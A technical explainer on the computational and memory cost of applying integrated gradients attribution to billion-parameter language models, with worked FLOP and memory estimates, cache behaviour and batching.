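# The computational cost of integrated gradients on billion-parameter language models

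## Integrated gradients applied to a language model's output

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It gives each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to a chosen output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, where the input is a prompt and the output is text. For example, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) used it in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* to identify which stretches of a model's written reasoning mattered for the correct final answer.

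IG needs no retraining and no change to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it takes only "a few calls to the standard gradient operator". Each call runs the model once forward and once backward, and IG averages the results over many points between a reference input and the real one. These runs require a lot of computation when the model has billions of parameters and the answer is hundreds of tokens long. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for this kind of analysis, describes the attribution of generated text as computationally demanding because the work is repeated for every output token.

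### From a prompt to a single number

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". Each token has a whole-number index in a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces that index with an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers stored in the token's row of a large table. A prompt of $S$ tokens becomes an array of $S \times d$ numbers.

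The array then goes through a stack of layers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from that position and the ones before it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, and out comes one number for each entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

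$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}, \qquad \log P(v) = \ell_v - \log \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probability of the first would be −0.41.

Generation is autoregressive: the model produces one token at a time. A selection procedure uses the model's probabilities to pick a token and appends it to the input, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms.

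IG explains one number at a time, called the target, which the analyst has to choose. The target can be a token's logit or its log-probability. The log-probability also depends on every other logit, so a token's logit can rise while its probability falls if the logits of other tokens rise more. The target can also be the difference between two tokens' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities because the softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used this kind of target in an experiment where Phi-3 models labelled a text as "Evaluation" or "Deployment".

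### What the forward and backward passes compute

A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass then works from output to input to compute the gradient of the target. The gradient contains one partial derivative for each input number, measuring how fast the target changes when that number changes slightly.

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The forward pass computes the three terms (0.693, 10 and −0.959) and combines them into 11.652. The backward pass starts at $y$ with the value 1 and goes through the same operations in reverse, multiplying by the derivative of each one. This gives $1/2 + 5 = 5.5$ for $x_1$ and $2 - \cos 5 \approx 1.72$ for $x_2$. The derivative of the product $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is the value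 of $x_2$, so the backward pass needs values from the forward pass, and the computer has to keep them in memory until it uses them. In a neural network, these intermediate values are the activations.

A single backward pass computes the derivatives of one target with respect to every input, however many there are. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers has about 4.1 million input numbers, so estimating these derivatives by changing each number separately would take millions of forward passes. Each additional target needs its own backward pass, because a backward pass starts from one scalar.

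Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights. IG also uses backpropagation, but it keeps the weights fixed and needs only the gradient with respect to the input.

### The formula and its finite sum

The gradient at the actual input can be misleading where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a score based only on this gradient gives the function's only input no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

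Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a reference input to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the function that maps the input to the target. The real input $x$ is a list of numbers whose $i$-th entry is $x_i$, and the baseline $x'$ is the reference input. $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the real input ($\alpha = 1$). The fraction is the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to the $i$-th number at that position. Since $\alpha$ covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of this derivative along the line. The factor in front is the change in the $i$-th number from the baseline to the real input. In a language model, $x$ holds all the embeddings of the prompt, so $i$ runs over $S \times d$ entries.

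Integrated gradients scores are always relative to a baseline, which the user has to choose. The baseline determines what the attribution measures (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of zeros, while Wang and colleagues used the embedding of the padding token, a filler that carries no content.

For a transformer the integral has no practical closed form, so a sum over $m$ points takes its place:

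$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This version spaces the points, called steps, evenly and weights them equally. This is one of several possible quadrature rules (methods for placing and weighting the points).

### Completeness, with an example by hand

IG has a property called completeness: the exact scores add up to the target's value at the real input minus its value at the baseline. The proof takes a few lines. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the target's value at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule,

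$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ does not depend on $\alpha$ and comes out of the integral, so each term turns into $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

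The argument requires $F$ to be continuous, and differentiable except at a negligible set of points.

An example is $F = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are now single numbers, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$. The line between them consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.5, so the score of $x$ is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The derivative with respect to $y$ is $x$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1, so the score of $y$ is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The scores add up to 6, which equals the rise from $F(0,0) = 0$ to $F(2,3) = 6$.

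The finite sum approaches the integral as $m$ grows. With $m = 1$, it uses only the gradient at the real input, $(3, 2)$, and the scores are 6 and 6. This shortcut is known as gradient × input, and its total of 12 is twice the true change. The total falls to 9 with $m = 2$, 6.6 with $m = 10$, and 6.12 with $m = 50$. The remaining error, called the completeness gap, is $6/m$ in this example, and users can check it to see how far the sum is from the integral.

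Completeness alone does not determine how the total is split between the inputs. Suppose the path went from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and then to $(2,3)$. While $x$ changes, $y$ is zero, so $F$ stays at zero. The scores would then be 0 for $x$ and 6 for $y$, which still sum to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

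Scores can also be negative. *Integrated Gradients*, a page in the documentation of the open-source model-explanation library Captum, gives the toy example $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ at the input $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first input scores 1.5 and the second scores −0.5 because it lowers the output. The gradient is zero along the first half of the line from the baseline to the input, so all of the attribution comes from the second half.

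### Why the gradients are taken at the embeddings

The formula needs points between the baseline and the input, but token indices have no meaningful values between them. Token 513 is halfway between tokens 512 and 514, yet it may be an unrelated word. The table lookup that turns an index into an embedding is also not differentiable, as Miglani and colleagues point out, so a gradient can only go back as far as the lookup's output. Embeddings are ordinary vectors, so the formula can use the points on the line between any two of them.

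Each token receives $d$ scores, but the user wants one. Wang and colleagues add them up, which preserves completeness because the token scores still sum to the change in the target. In an experiment on gender bias in translation, Sarti and colleagues instead took the length (the L2 norm) of each token's vector of scores. The resulting token scores have no sign and no longer sum to the change in the target.

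A point halfway along the line usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the model runs on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example where IG, with a baseline of zeros, put disproportionate weight on the early tokens of a prompt and obscured "Columbia", the word that carried the meaning. The gradients were large near the baseline and dominated the average. The paper concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models, but one example cannot show how often this happens, and the score was again a vector length, not the signed sum. More steps along the same path would not remove the problem, because it comes from the path itself.

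### One answer, many targets

A classifier gives one output for each input, and one set of attribution scores explains it. A language model generates an answer as a series of tokens, and Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, treat each token as a separate classification over the vocabulary, with its own set of scores. Each generated token becomes part of the input for later ones, so if a prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 100, the first answer token has 200 predecessors to score and the last has 299. The scores form a table with one row for each generated token and one column for each token that came before.

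Once the answer is known, a single forward pass over the prompt and answer together produces the logits at all 100 answer positions. If the user wants the rows separately, however, each row needs its own backward pass because each has a different target.

The user can avoid this by merging the targets. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the summed log-probability of the whole answer as its target, and Captum does the same when the user supplies a target string. The merged target gives the same prompt scores as adding up the 100 rows, provided every row uses the same path, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. According to *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a plain gradient for a 2,000-token reasoning trace takes one forward and one backward pass when the tokens share one target. IG would repeat both passes at each step along the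 path.

Adding up the rows hides which part of the answer each prompt token influenced. Walker and Ewetz also object that it ignores indirect influence, where a prompt token shapes an early part of the answer and that part shapes a later one. Their method keeps the full table and traces influence through it. They report average gains of up to 40% in how faithfully the scores reflect the model's behaviour, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They score whole sentences instead of single tokens to reduce the amount of computation.

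There can be several targets even when the model generates no text. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, treats the summed log-probability of each option in a multiple-choice question as a separate target. It uses gradient × input, partly because this method needs only one forward and one backward pass. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had a single target, the final answer, and their input was a reasoning trace that could run to thousands of tokens.

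The compute needed for an IG analysis thus depends on four quantities. The number of parameters $N$ determines the arithmetic per token in each pass. The sequence length $S$ is the number of tokens in the pass, including any part of the answer that serves as input. The other two are the number of steps $m$ and the number of targets $T$, which is 100 for the token-by-token table above and 1 for the merged version. For a given model and text, $N$ and $S$ are fixed, so the user can only reduce $m$ and $T$.

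## Forward and backward passes per explained token

Researchers measure the arithmetic in a pass in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The count depends only on the model and the text, so researchers can compare IG with ordinary text generation before choosing hardware.

### FLOP in a forward and a backward pass

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. To compute $y = Wx$ for a token's vector $x$, each weight in $W$ multiplies one number from $x$, and the product is added to a running sum. A matrix with $n$ weights therefore takes $2n$ FLOP per token. If the matrices have $N$ weights in total, a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) uses this figure and excludes embedding parameters from $N$ because doing so gave cleaner scaling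 laws.

The backward pass arrives at the same matrix with $\bar{y}$, the derivatives of the target with respect to $y$. In training, it then computes two products:

$$\bar{x} = W^{\top}\bar{y}, \qquad \bar{W} = \bar{y}\,x^{\top}$$

The vector $\bar{x}$ holds the derivatives with respect to the layer's input, which are used to continue the calculation in the preceding layer. The matrix $\bar{W}$ holds the derivatives with respect to the weights, which training uses to update them. *TESSERA v2* (2026) shows for a single layer that each takes $2n$ FLOP per token to compute. A training backward pass therefore takes about $4N$ FLOP per token, and the forward and backward passes together take $6N$.

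IG doesn't update the weights, and backpropagating to earlier layers doesn't require the weight gradients $\bar{W}$. The backward pass can therefore compute only the activation gradients $\bar{x}$ at every layer back to the embeddings, which takes $2N$ FLOP per token. Together with the forward pass, the total is $4N$ FLOP per token.

Engineers already separate the two products for other reasons. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan et al., 2024) schedules them at different times to reduce processor idle time in large training runs. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, is a closer parallel because it skips the weight gradient $\bar{W}$ for the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines) reports that LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the FLOPs of full fine-tuning. IG has no added matrices, so it takes $4N/6N$,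 exactly two thirds. A program that computes the weight gradients anyway does 50% more work than IG requires.

One target on a sequence of $S$ tokens with $m$ steps thus takes about

$$C \approx 4N \cdot S \cdot m$$

A plain gradient takes $4N \cdot S$ FLOPs, so IG with $m$ steps takes $m$ times as many. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that IG takes approximately 20 times as much computation in practice as the paper's own single-gradient score, which is about what 20 steps would give.

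For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ should count only the parameters that each token activates, because each layer contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that adding blocks raises the total parameter count but leaves the activated number roughly the same. The last matrix, which produces the logits, adds $2dV$ FLOP per token to the forward pass for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $V = 128{,}000$, this is about a billion FLOP, or 7% of a forward pass through 8 billion parameters. IG needs logits only at the positions of the tokens it explains, so explaining a single target avoids nearly all of this computation.

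### The attention term

The $2N$ count covers only multiplications by weights. It omits the multiplications between activations in attention, where each layer compares every token's vector with those of other tokens and then takes a weighted average of vectors from those tokens. The work per token grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives this work as $4S^2d$ FLOP per layer in a forward pass, or $4Sd$ per token. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives half as much, which is correct for software that skips the later tokens that a generative model ignores at each position.

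IG saves nothing here by dropping the weight gradients. Both factors depend on the embeddings, so the backward pass has to compute a gradient for each of them, and attention takes twice as much backward as forward, just as in training. For a model with $L$ layers, the full count becomes

$$C \approx S \cdot m \,\big(4N + 12\,L\,S\,d\big)$$

with 6 in place of 12 if the software skips the later tokens.

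How To Scale Your Model calculates that, when training a transformer of typical proportions, attention takes more compute than the weight multiplications only beyond $S = 8d$. IG does two thirds as many weight multiplications and the same amount of attention, so its crossover is at about $5.3d$. For a model with 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, which has roughly 8 billion parameters, that is a little above 20,000 tokens, or a little above 40,000 if the software skips attention to later tokens.

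For a text of 1,200 tokens, attention adds only 3 to 6% to the total on such a model. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, it adds 25 to 50%, so $4NSm$ is a serious underestimate. Some models limit this growth. *CWM* (2025) presents a 32-billion-parameter coding model in which some layers use sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to nearby tokens. In those layers, the attention work per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window.

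### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from the formulas, without the attention term, for a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens and 50 steps. Generation appears twice because language models normally use a cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again.

| Task | Calculation | FLOP | Multiple of cached generation |
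|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer with a cache | $2N \times 1{,}200$ | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 |
| Generate the answer without a cache | $2N \times 219{,}900$ | $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 183 |
| IG for the summed log-probability | $4N \times 1{,}200 \times 50$ | $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | 100 |
| IG for each answer token separately | $4N \times 219{,}900 \times 50$ | $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ | about 18,300 |

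The number 219,900 is the sum of the sequence lengths. The first answer token has 1,000 tokens before it, the second has 1,001, and the last has 1,199. In the rows with 1,200, the exact length is 1,199, because the model does not have to process the final answer token to predict it.

Explaining the summed target takes 100 times as many FLOP as generating the answer because each of the 50 steps takes twice the FLOP of a forward pass. With $m$ steps, the multiple is $2m$ for any model size or text length. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for the same explanation, but generating the answer would also take 8.75 times as many FLOP as before.

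Token-by-token explanation multiplies this factor of 100 by another 183, because it processes the text again for every answer token. A summed target takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while 200 separate targets take 10,000 of each. Explaining the whole answer as one sum takes no more computation than explaining its last token alone, since both need passes over the same 1,199 tokens.

This multiplication applies to many attribution methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that even methods that combine gradients with the model's attention weights have to produce their scores step by step through the generated text. IG further multiplies the number of passes by $m$.

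### Why the cache does not help

In every layer, attention turns each token's vector into a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how much of the value to pass to them. Earlier tokens do not change during generation, so the model can compute their keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache.

*Block Transformer* (2024) describes the two resulting phases, in which the model first processes the entire prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache, then processes one new token at a time. Without the cache, the model would have to encode the whole sequence again for every new token, as *MAPLE* (2025) points out.

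IG gives each interpolated token a different embedding at every step, so the token's keys and values change too. From the second layer on, the keys and values of all later tokens also change, even if their own embeddings stay fixed, because those tokens have attended to the interpolated ones. The answer's cache therefore cannot be reused across steps, even when only the prompt is interpolated.

The cache from generation also lacks the record of how the model computed the stored keys and values from the embeddings. Without that record, a backward pass cannot carry gradients from the cache back to the prompt.

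The exception is a block of fixed tokens at the start of the sequence. Nothing before them changes, and causal attention prevents them from reading anything after them, so their keys and values are the same at all $m$ steps. One forward pass can compute them for the entire analysis. They also need no backward pass, since none of their activations depend on an interpolated embedding. If the first 600 tokens of the example prompt are standing instructions that the user does not want to explain, the summed target takes

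$$2N \times 600 \;+\; 4N \times 600 \times 50 \;\approx\; 9.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is about half of the original $1.9 \times 10^{15}$.

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies models that write reasoning before turning a query into a search vector. It applies IG to the generated reasoning, with 16 steps and a padding-token baseline, and keeps the image and prompt fixed. The fixed input before the reasoning has the same keys and values at all 16 steps, so a program could compute them once.

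The position of the fixed tokens affects how much computation is needed. If the user interpolates a question at the start of the prompt and keeps a long document after it fixed, the document's keys and values change at every step, and the gradient has to pass back through the document to reach the question. Fixing tokens also changes what the scores measure, because they then add up to the effect of replacing only the remaining tokens, with the fixed ones present at both ends of the path.

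### One forward pass for many targets

Within a single step, all 200 targets can still share one forward pass. Running the model over the prompt and the answer gives their logits at an interpolated position $\alpha$, as it does at the real input. Causal attention keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so these logits match those from separate runs on the shorter texts.

Targets can share forward passes only if they all use the same steps and the same baseline for each input token. If the user chose a different baseline for each answer token, the interpolated embeddings would differ between targets, and each target would need its own forward passes.

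The backward passes remain separate. With $T$ targets of similar length, the program runs $T + 1$ passes per step where it previously ran $2T$. Forward and backward passes take about the same amount of arithmetic in IG, so the saving is

$$\frac{2T - (T+1)}{2T} = \frac{T-1}{2T}$$

The saving is 25% for two targets and 40% for five, and approaches 50% as the number of targets grows. In the example, the compute needed for token-by-token explanation falls from $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ to about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which is still about 9,200 times the compute needed for generation.

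A simple program saves somewhat less, because a backward pass through the shared computation usually also processes the positions after the explained token's logits, where the gradient is zero. If all 200 backward passes cover the full 1,200 positions, the saving drops to 45%. The program also has to keep the activations of the shared forward pass until the last backward pass has used them.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) has the same cost structure, although it uses a different method, based partly on second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. To explain a span of several tokens, it combines the scores for each target position. The whole span shares the forward pass, but the cost still grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

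### What the summed target loses

Merging the targets into one sum removes this growth. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different attribution method, holding the generated response fixed and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. With IG, the attribution scores for this sum equal the sum of the scores for each token's log-probability. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this property, linearity, among the axioms that researchers use to single out attribution methods.

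Because integrated gradients is linear, a prompt word's score for the whole answer equals the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens, but the user cannot recover those individual scores from the sum. For example, if a word contributes +2 to the log-probability of one answer token and −2 to that of another, its score for the whole answer is 0, the same as for a word with no influence.

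An answer may also contain only one token of interest, such as a date in a 200-token paragraph. The other 199 tokens enter the sum with equal weight, so words in the prompt that affect the paragraph's style or layout can receive higher scores than the words that determined the date. Liang and colleagues allow the target to be any span of the response. Targeting only the date avoids the problem, and one IG run for the date takes no more compute than one for the whole paragraph.

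Grouping tokens by sentence is a compromise for users who want some detail about the whole answer. With ten sentences of 20 tokens each and one summed target per sentence, the example takes about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, or about 900 times the compute used for generation. Sharing the forward pass would reduce this to about 500 times. Contributions no longer cancel across sentences, though they can still cancel within one. Walker and Ewetz's attribution graphs, which trace how each part of an answer depends on the prompt and on earlier parts, also require separate scores.

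The choice of target therefore affects the amount of compute far more than sharing the forward pass does. In the example, sharing reduces compute by a factor of two, while merging all the targets reduces it by a factor of 183. Merging makes sense when the question is about the answer as a whole. Finding which prompt word led to which answer word requires separate targets, and picking a few answer tokens usually takes less compute than filling in the full table.

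### Total work and waiting time

IG need not take a hundred times as long as generation when it uses a hundred times the FLOP, because the two run into different hardware limits. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, names three such limits: the speed of arithmetic, the speed of moving data, and the amount of memory.

To produce one token, the processor reads all of the model's weights from memory and uses each for just one multiplication and one addition. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) therefore describes generation as limited by memory bandwidth unless the machine serves many requests together. When processing a prompt, the processor reads each weight once and uses it for all of the prompt's tokens, so the speed of arithmetic is the limit instead. IG's passes resemble prompt processing because they take in the entire text at once.

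This rough calculation assumes a processor that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and reads 3 terabytes per second, roughly the figures for an Nvidia H100. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each occupy 16 gigabytes. Reading them once for each of the 200 answer tokens takes a little over one second, while the arithmetic for those tokens takes only about 3 milliseconds. IG for the summed target takes at least 1.9 seconds of arithmetic. Under these ideal conditions, the explanation takes less than twice as long as the answer, although it needs 100 times the FLOP.

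Token-by-token explanation takes almost six minutes on the same assumptions, or about three minutes with shared forward passes. These times are lower bounds because real programs reach neither peak speed. When a busy server generates answers for many users together, each reading of the weights serves all of them. Each answer then takes much less machine time, and the ratio moves back towards 100.

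The steps of IG are independent, so the program can compute all 50 gradients at once and add them up afterwards. Text generation can't be parallelized this way, because each new token depends on the one before it. The forum post *how fast can we perform a forward pass* points out that if a machine runs 1,000 passes in parallel and each takes one second, the latency of a pass is still one second, not one millisecond.

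With 50 processors, each holding a copy of the model, every processor could run one step. At peak speed, the wait for the summed target would fall from 1.9 seconds to about 0.04 seconds, plus the time to combine the results. Each processor would send one gradient for the text, about 4.9 million numbers, which is small compared with the model's 8 billion weights. The total work would stay the same, and so would the bill if the user pays by processor time. Separate targets can also run in parallel, but the layers within a pass must run in order because each needs the previous layer's result, and the backward pass must wait for the forward pass.

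On a single processor, running steps together saves more time for short texts than for long ones. The assumed machine can perform about 333 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. At two bytes per weight, a pass performs one FLOP per byte for each token, so arithmetic, rather than memory reads, becomes the limit at roughly 333 tokens. A 40-token prompt leaves most of the processor idle, so eight steps could run together in about the time of one. A 1,200-token text already keeps the processor busy, so running several steps together would save little time and require holding all their activations in memory at once.

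Larger models make the steps harder to run in parallel. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so each copy needs at least two processors for the weights alone. Running all 50 steps at once on separate copies would take at least 100 processors. A user with only a few has to run most of the steps one after another.

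## Memory needed for the backward passes

Running many steps at once saves time only if the GPU has enough memory for them. During an IG run, that memory holds the model's weights, the activations stored for the backward pass, the logits, and temporary space for intermediate results. The weights take the same space regardless of how many steps are in a batch, but the activations and logits grow with both the number of steps and the length of the text.

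Training needs more memory than IG for the same model. Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator*, count 18 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, four for its gradient, and twelve for the values used to update the weight. For 8 billion parameters, this comes to 144 GB. IG leaves the weights unchanged, so of these 18 bytes it needs only the two for the weight, or 16 GB.

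### Why inference can discard activations

A model that only generates text can overwrite a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, keeping just the keys and values of earlier tokens. For 1,000 tokens, these take about 0.5 GB in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and less if several attention heads share them.

The backward pass also needs the other values, in reverse order, so those from the first layer stay in memory longest. Stored activations accumulate throughout the forward pass and typically peak just as the backward pass begins (PyTorch, 2025).

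Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, measured how memory use grows with depth in a plain stack of convolution layers. Each layer's output took 512 MiB. When no gradients were needed, memory use stopped growing after two layers, because at most three arrays of that size existed at once. When every layer was trainable, each additional layer added 512 MiB.

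### A worked example

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the activations that a transformer layer stores during training. For $S$ tokens, width $d$ and $a$ attention heads, with 16-bit activations, it is

$$\text{bytes per layer} = S\,d\left(34 + 5\,\frac{aS}{d}\right)$$

The second term is for attention matrices, which hold one number for every pair of tokens in every head. Modern attention software doesn't store them, so the example leaves them out. For 1,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the first term gives

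$$34 \times 1{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \approx 4.5 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

The logits add 4 bytes per vocabulary entry for each input token, because software usually computes them in 32-bit precision. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and an input of about 1,000 tokens, they take about 0.5 GB. A model of this shape has roughly 8 billion parameters.

| Data in memory | One step | 50 steps in one batch |
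|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 16.0 GB | 16.0 GB |
| Stored activations | 4.5 GB | 222.8 GB |
| Logits at all positions, 32-bit | 0.5 GB | 25.6 GB |
| Total without workspace | 21.0 GB | 264.4 GB |

A single step fits easily on an 80 GB GPU, while 50 steps together would need more than three of them.

The workspace is harder to calculate. It includes temporary buffers and memory lost to fragmentation, where the free space is split into pieces too small to use. Fujii and colleagues ran 454 training experiments and never ran out of memory when their estimated memory use was below 80% of the GPU's capacity. The same margin is a reasonable starting point for IG, although their experiments only covered training. On an 80 GB GPU, that leaves 64 GB for the items in the table.

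The activations stored for a backward pass can also take far more memory than the ones interpretability researchers usually record. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records one vector per token and layer, and puts the total at about 2 GB for 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At 34 bytes per vector element instead of 2, a backward pass through the same model would need about 33 GB.

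### Freezing the weights

The 34 bytes include values that IG doesn't need. A linear layer has two gradients, and only the gradient for the weights, $\bar{y}\,x^{\top}$, contains the layer's input $x$. If the weights are frozen, the program can discard $x$ after the forward pass.

*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) points out that nonlinear operations still need their stored values. These operations include normalization (which rescales each token's vector), attention, and the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The table below splits Korthikanti and colleagues' 34 bytes into these parts and shows how many bytes remain for IG. It assumes that the attention kernel (the GPU program that computes attention) keeps its output for the backward pass.

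| Stored values | Training (bytes) | IG with frozen weights (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalizations | 4 | 4 |
| Shared input to the query, key and value matrices | 2 | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6 | 6 |
| Attention output | 2 | 2 |
| Input to the first feed-forward matrix | 2 | 0 |
| Input to the nonlinear function | 8 | 8 |
| Input to the second feed-forward matrix | 8 | 0 |
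| Dropout masks | 2 | 0 |
| Total per token, unit of width and layer | 34 | 20 |

IG runs without dropout, which randomly switches off values during training. At 20 bytes, a step in the example stores 2.6 GB instead of 4.5 GB. *MISA* (2025) gives a similar count for a frozen layer, with eight 16-bit numbers (16 bytes) plus the attention matrix. Making the query matrix trainable adds one more number, the matrix's input.

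Llama-type models store more because their feed-forward block multiplies two wide intermediate vectors. Fujii and colleagues' formula for these models gives 41 bytes in training at the proportions of Llama 3 8B, so 34 is too low as a bound on training memory. Freezing the weights removes 11 of the 41 bytes, and the remaining 30 take 3.9 GB per step. The 4.5 GB estimate is therefore an upper bound for IG on both designs if the weights are frozen and the software doesn't store attention matrices.

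By this count, freezing the weights removes about 27% of the stored activations in a Llama-type model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates a reduction of about 20% at similar proportions for software that also stores attention matrices, which makes the total larger. Most of the remaining activations are in the feed-forward block. In *Mixture-of-Channels*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) profiled two Llama models during training and found that this block stored about 2.3 times as much as attention.

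The saving isn't always automatic. Model weights in PyTorch are trainable by default, so the library stores the linear layers' inputs even if the user later asks only for the gradient at the embeddings. To avoid this, the user has to freeze the weights before the forward pass. Bhatia and Dangel found that PyTorch's ordinary linear layers then discard their inputs, but its convolution layers still store theirs.

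A neighbouring operation may also store the same array. In the image model ResNet-101, Bhatia and Dangel replaced the convolution layers with versions that discard their inputs, but peak memory fell only from 7.83 to 7.78 GiB because the preceding ReLU operations still stored the same values. When they replaced those as well, the peak fell to 5.24 GiB. In the table above, the attention output stays in memory for the same reason, although it isn't needed to differentiate through the frozen matrix that follows.

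Bhatia and Dangel also found that skipping the weight gradients saved time. Llama 3 8B took 1.13 seconds with only the input differentiable and 1.39 seconds with all parameters trainable. For T5, they reported that peak memory fell to 78% of the fully trainable case.

Fine-tuning methods that train only the top layers can save more memory, since their backward pass stops there. IG's backward pass has to reach the embeddings, so every layer must store activations for all tokens except a block of fixed tokens at the start of the text. If 600 of the 1,000 tokens are fixed instructions, the 4.5 GB falls to 1.8 GB, plus the keys and values of the fixed tokens.

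### Splitting the steps into batches

The simplest way to reduce memory use is to process fewer steps at a time. A GPU with enough memory for several steps can run out when a program processes 50 in one batch, as a user reported in the forum thread *Gradient memory Issue*. Captum's `internal_batch_size` setting splits the steps into smaller batches.

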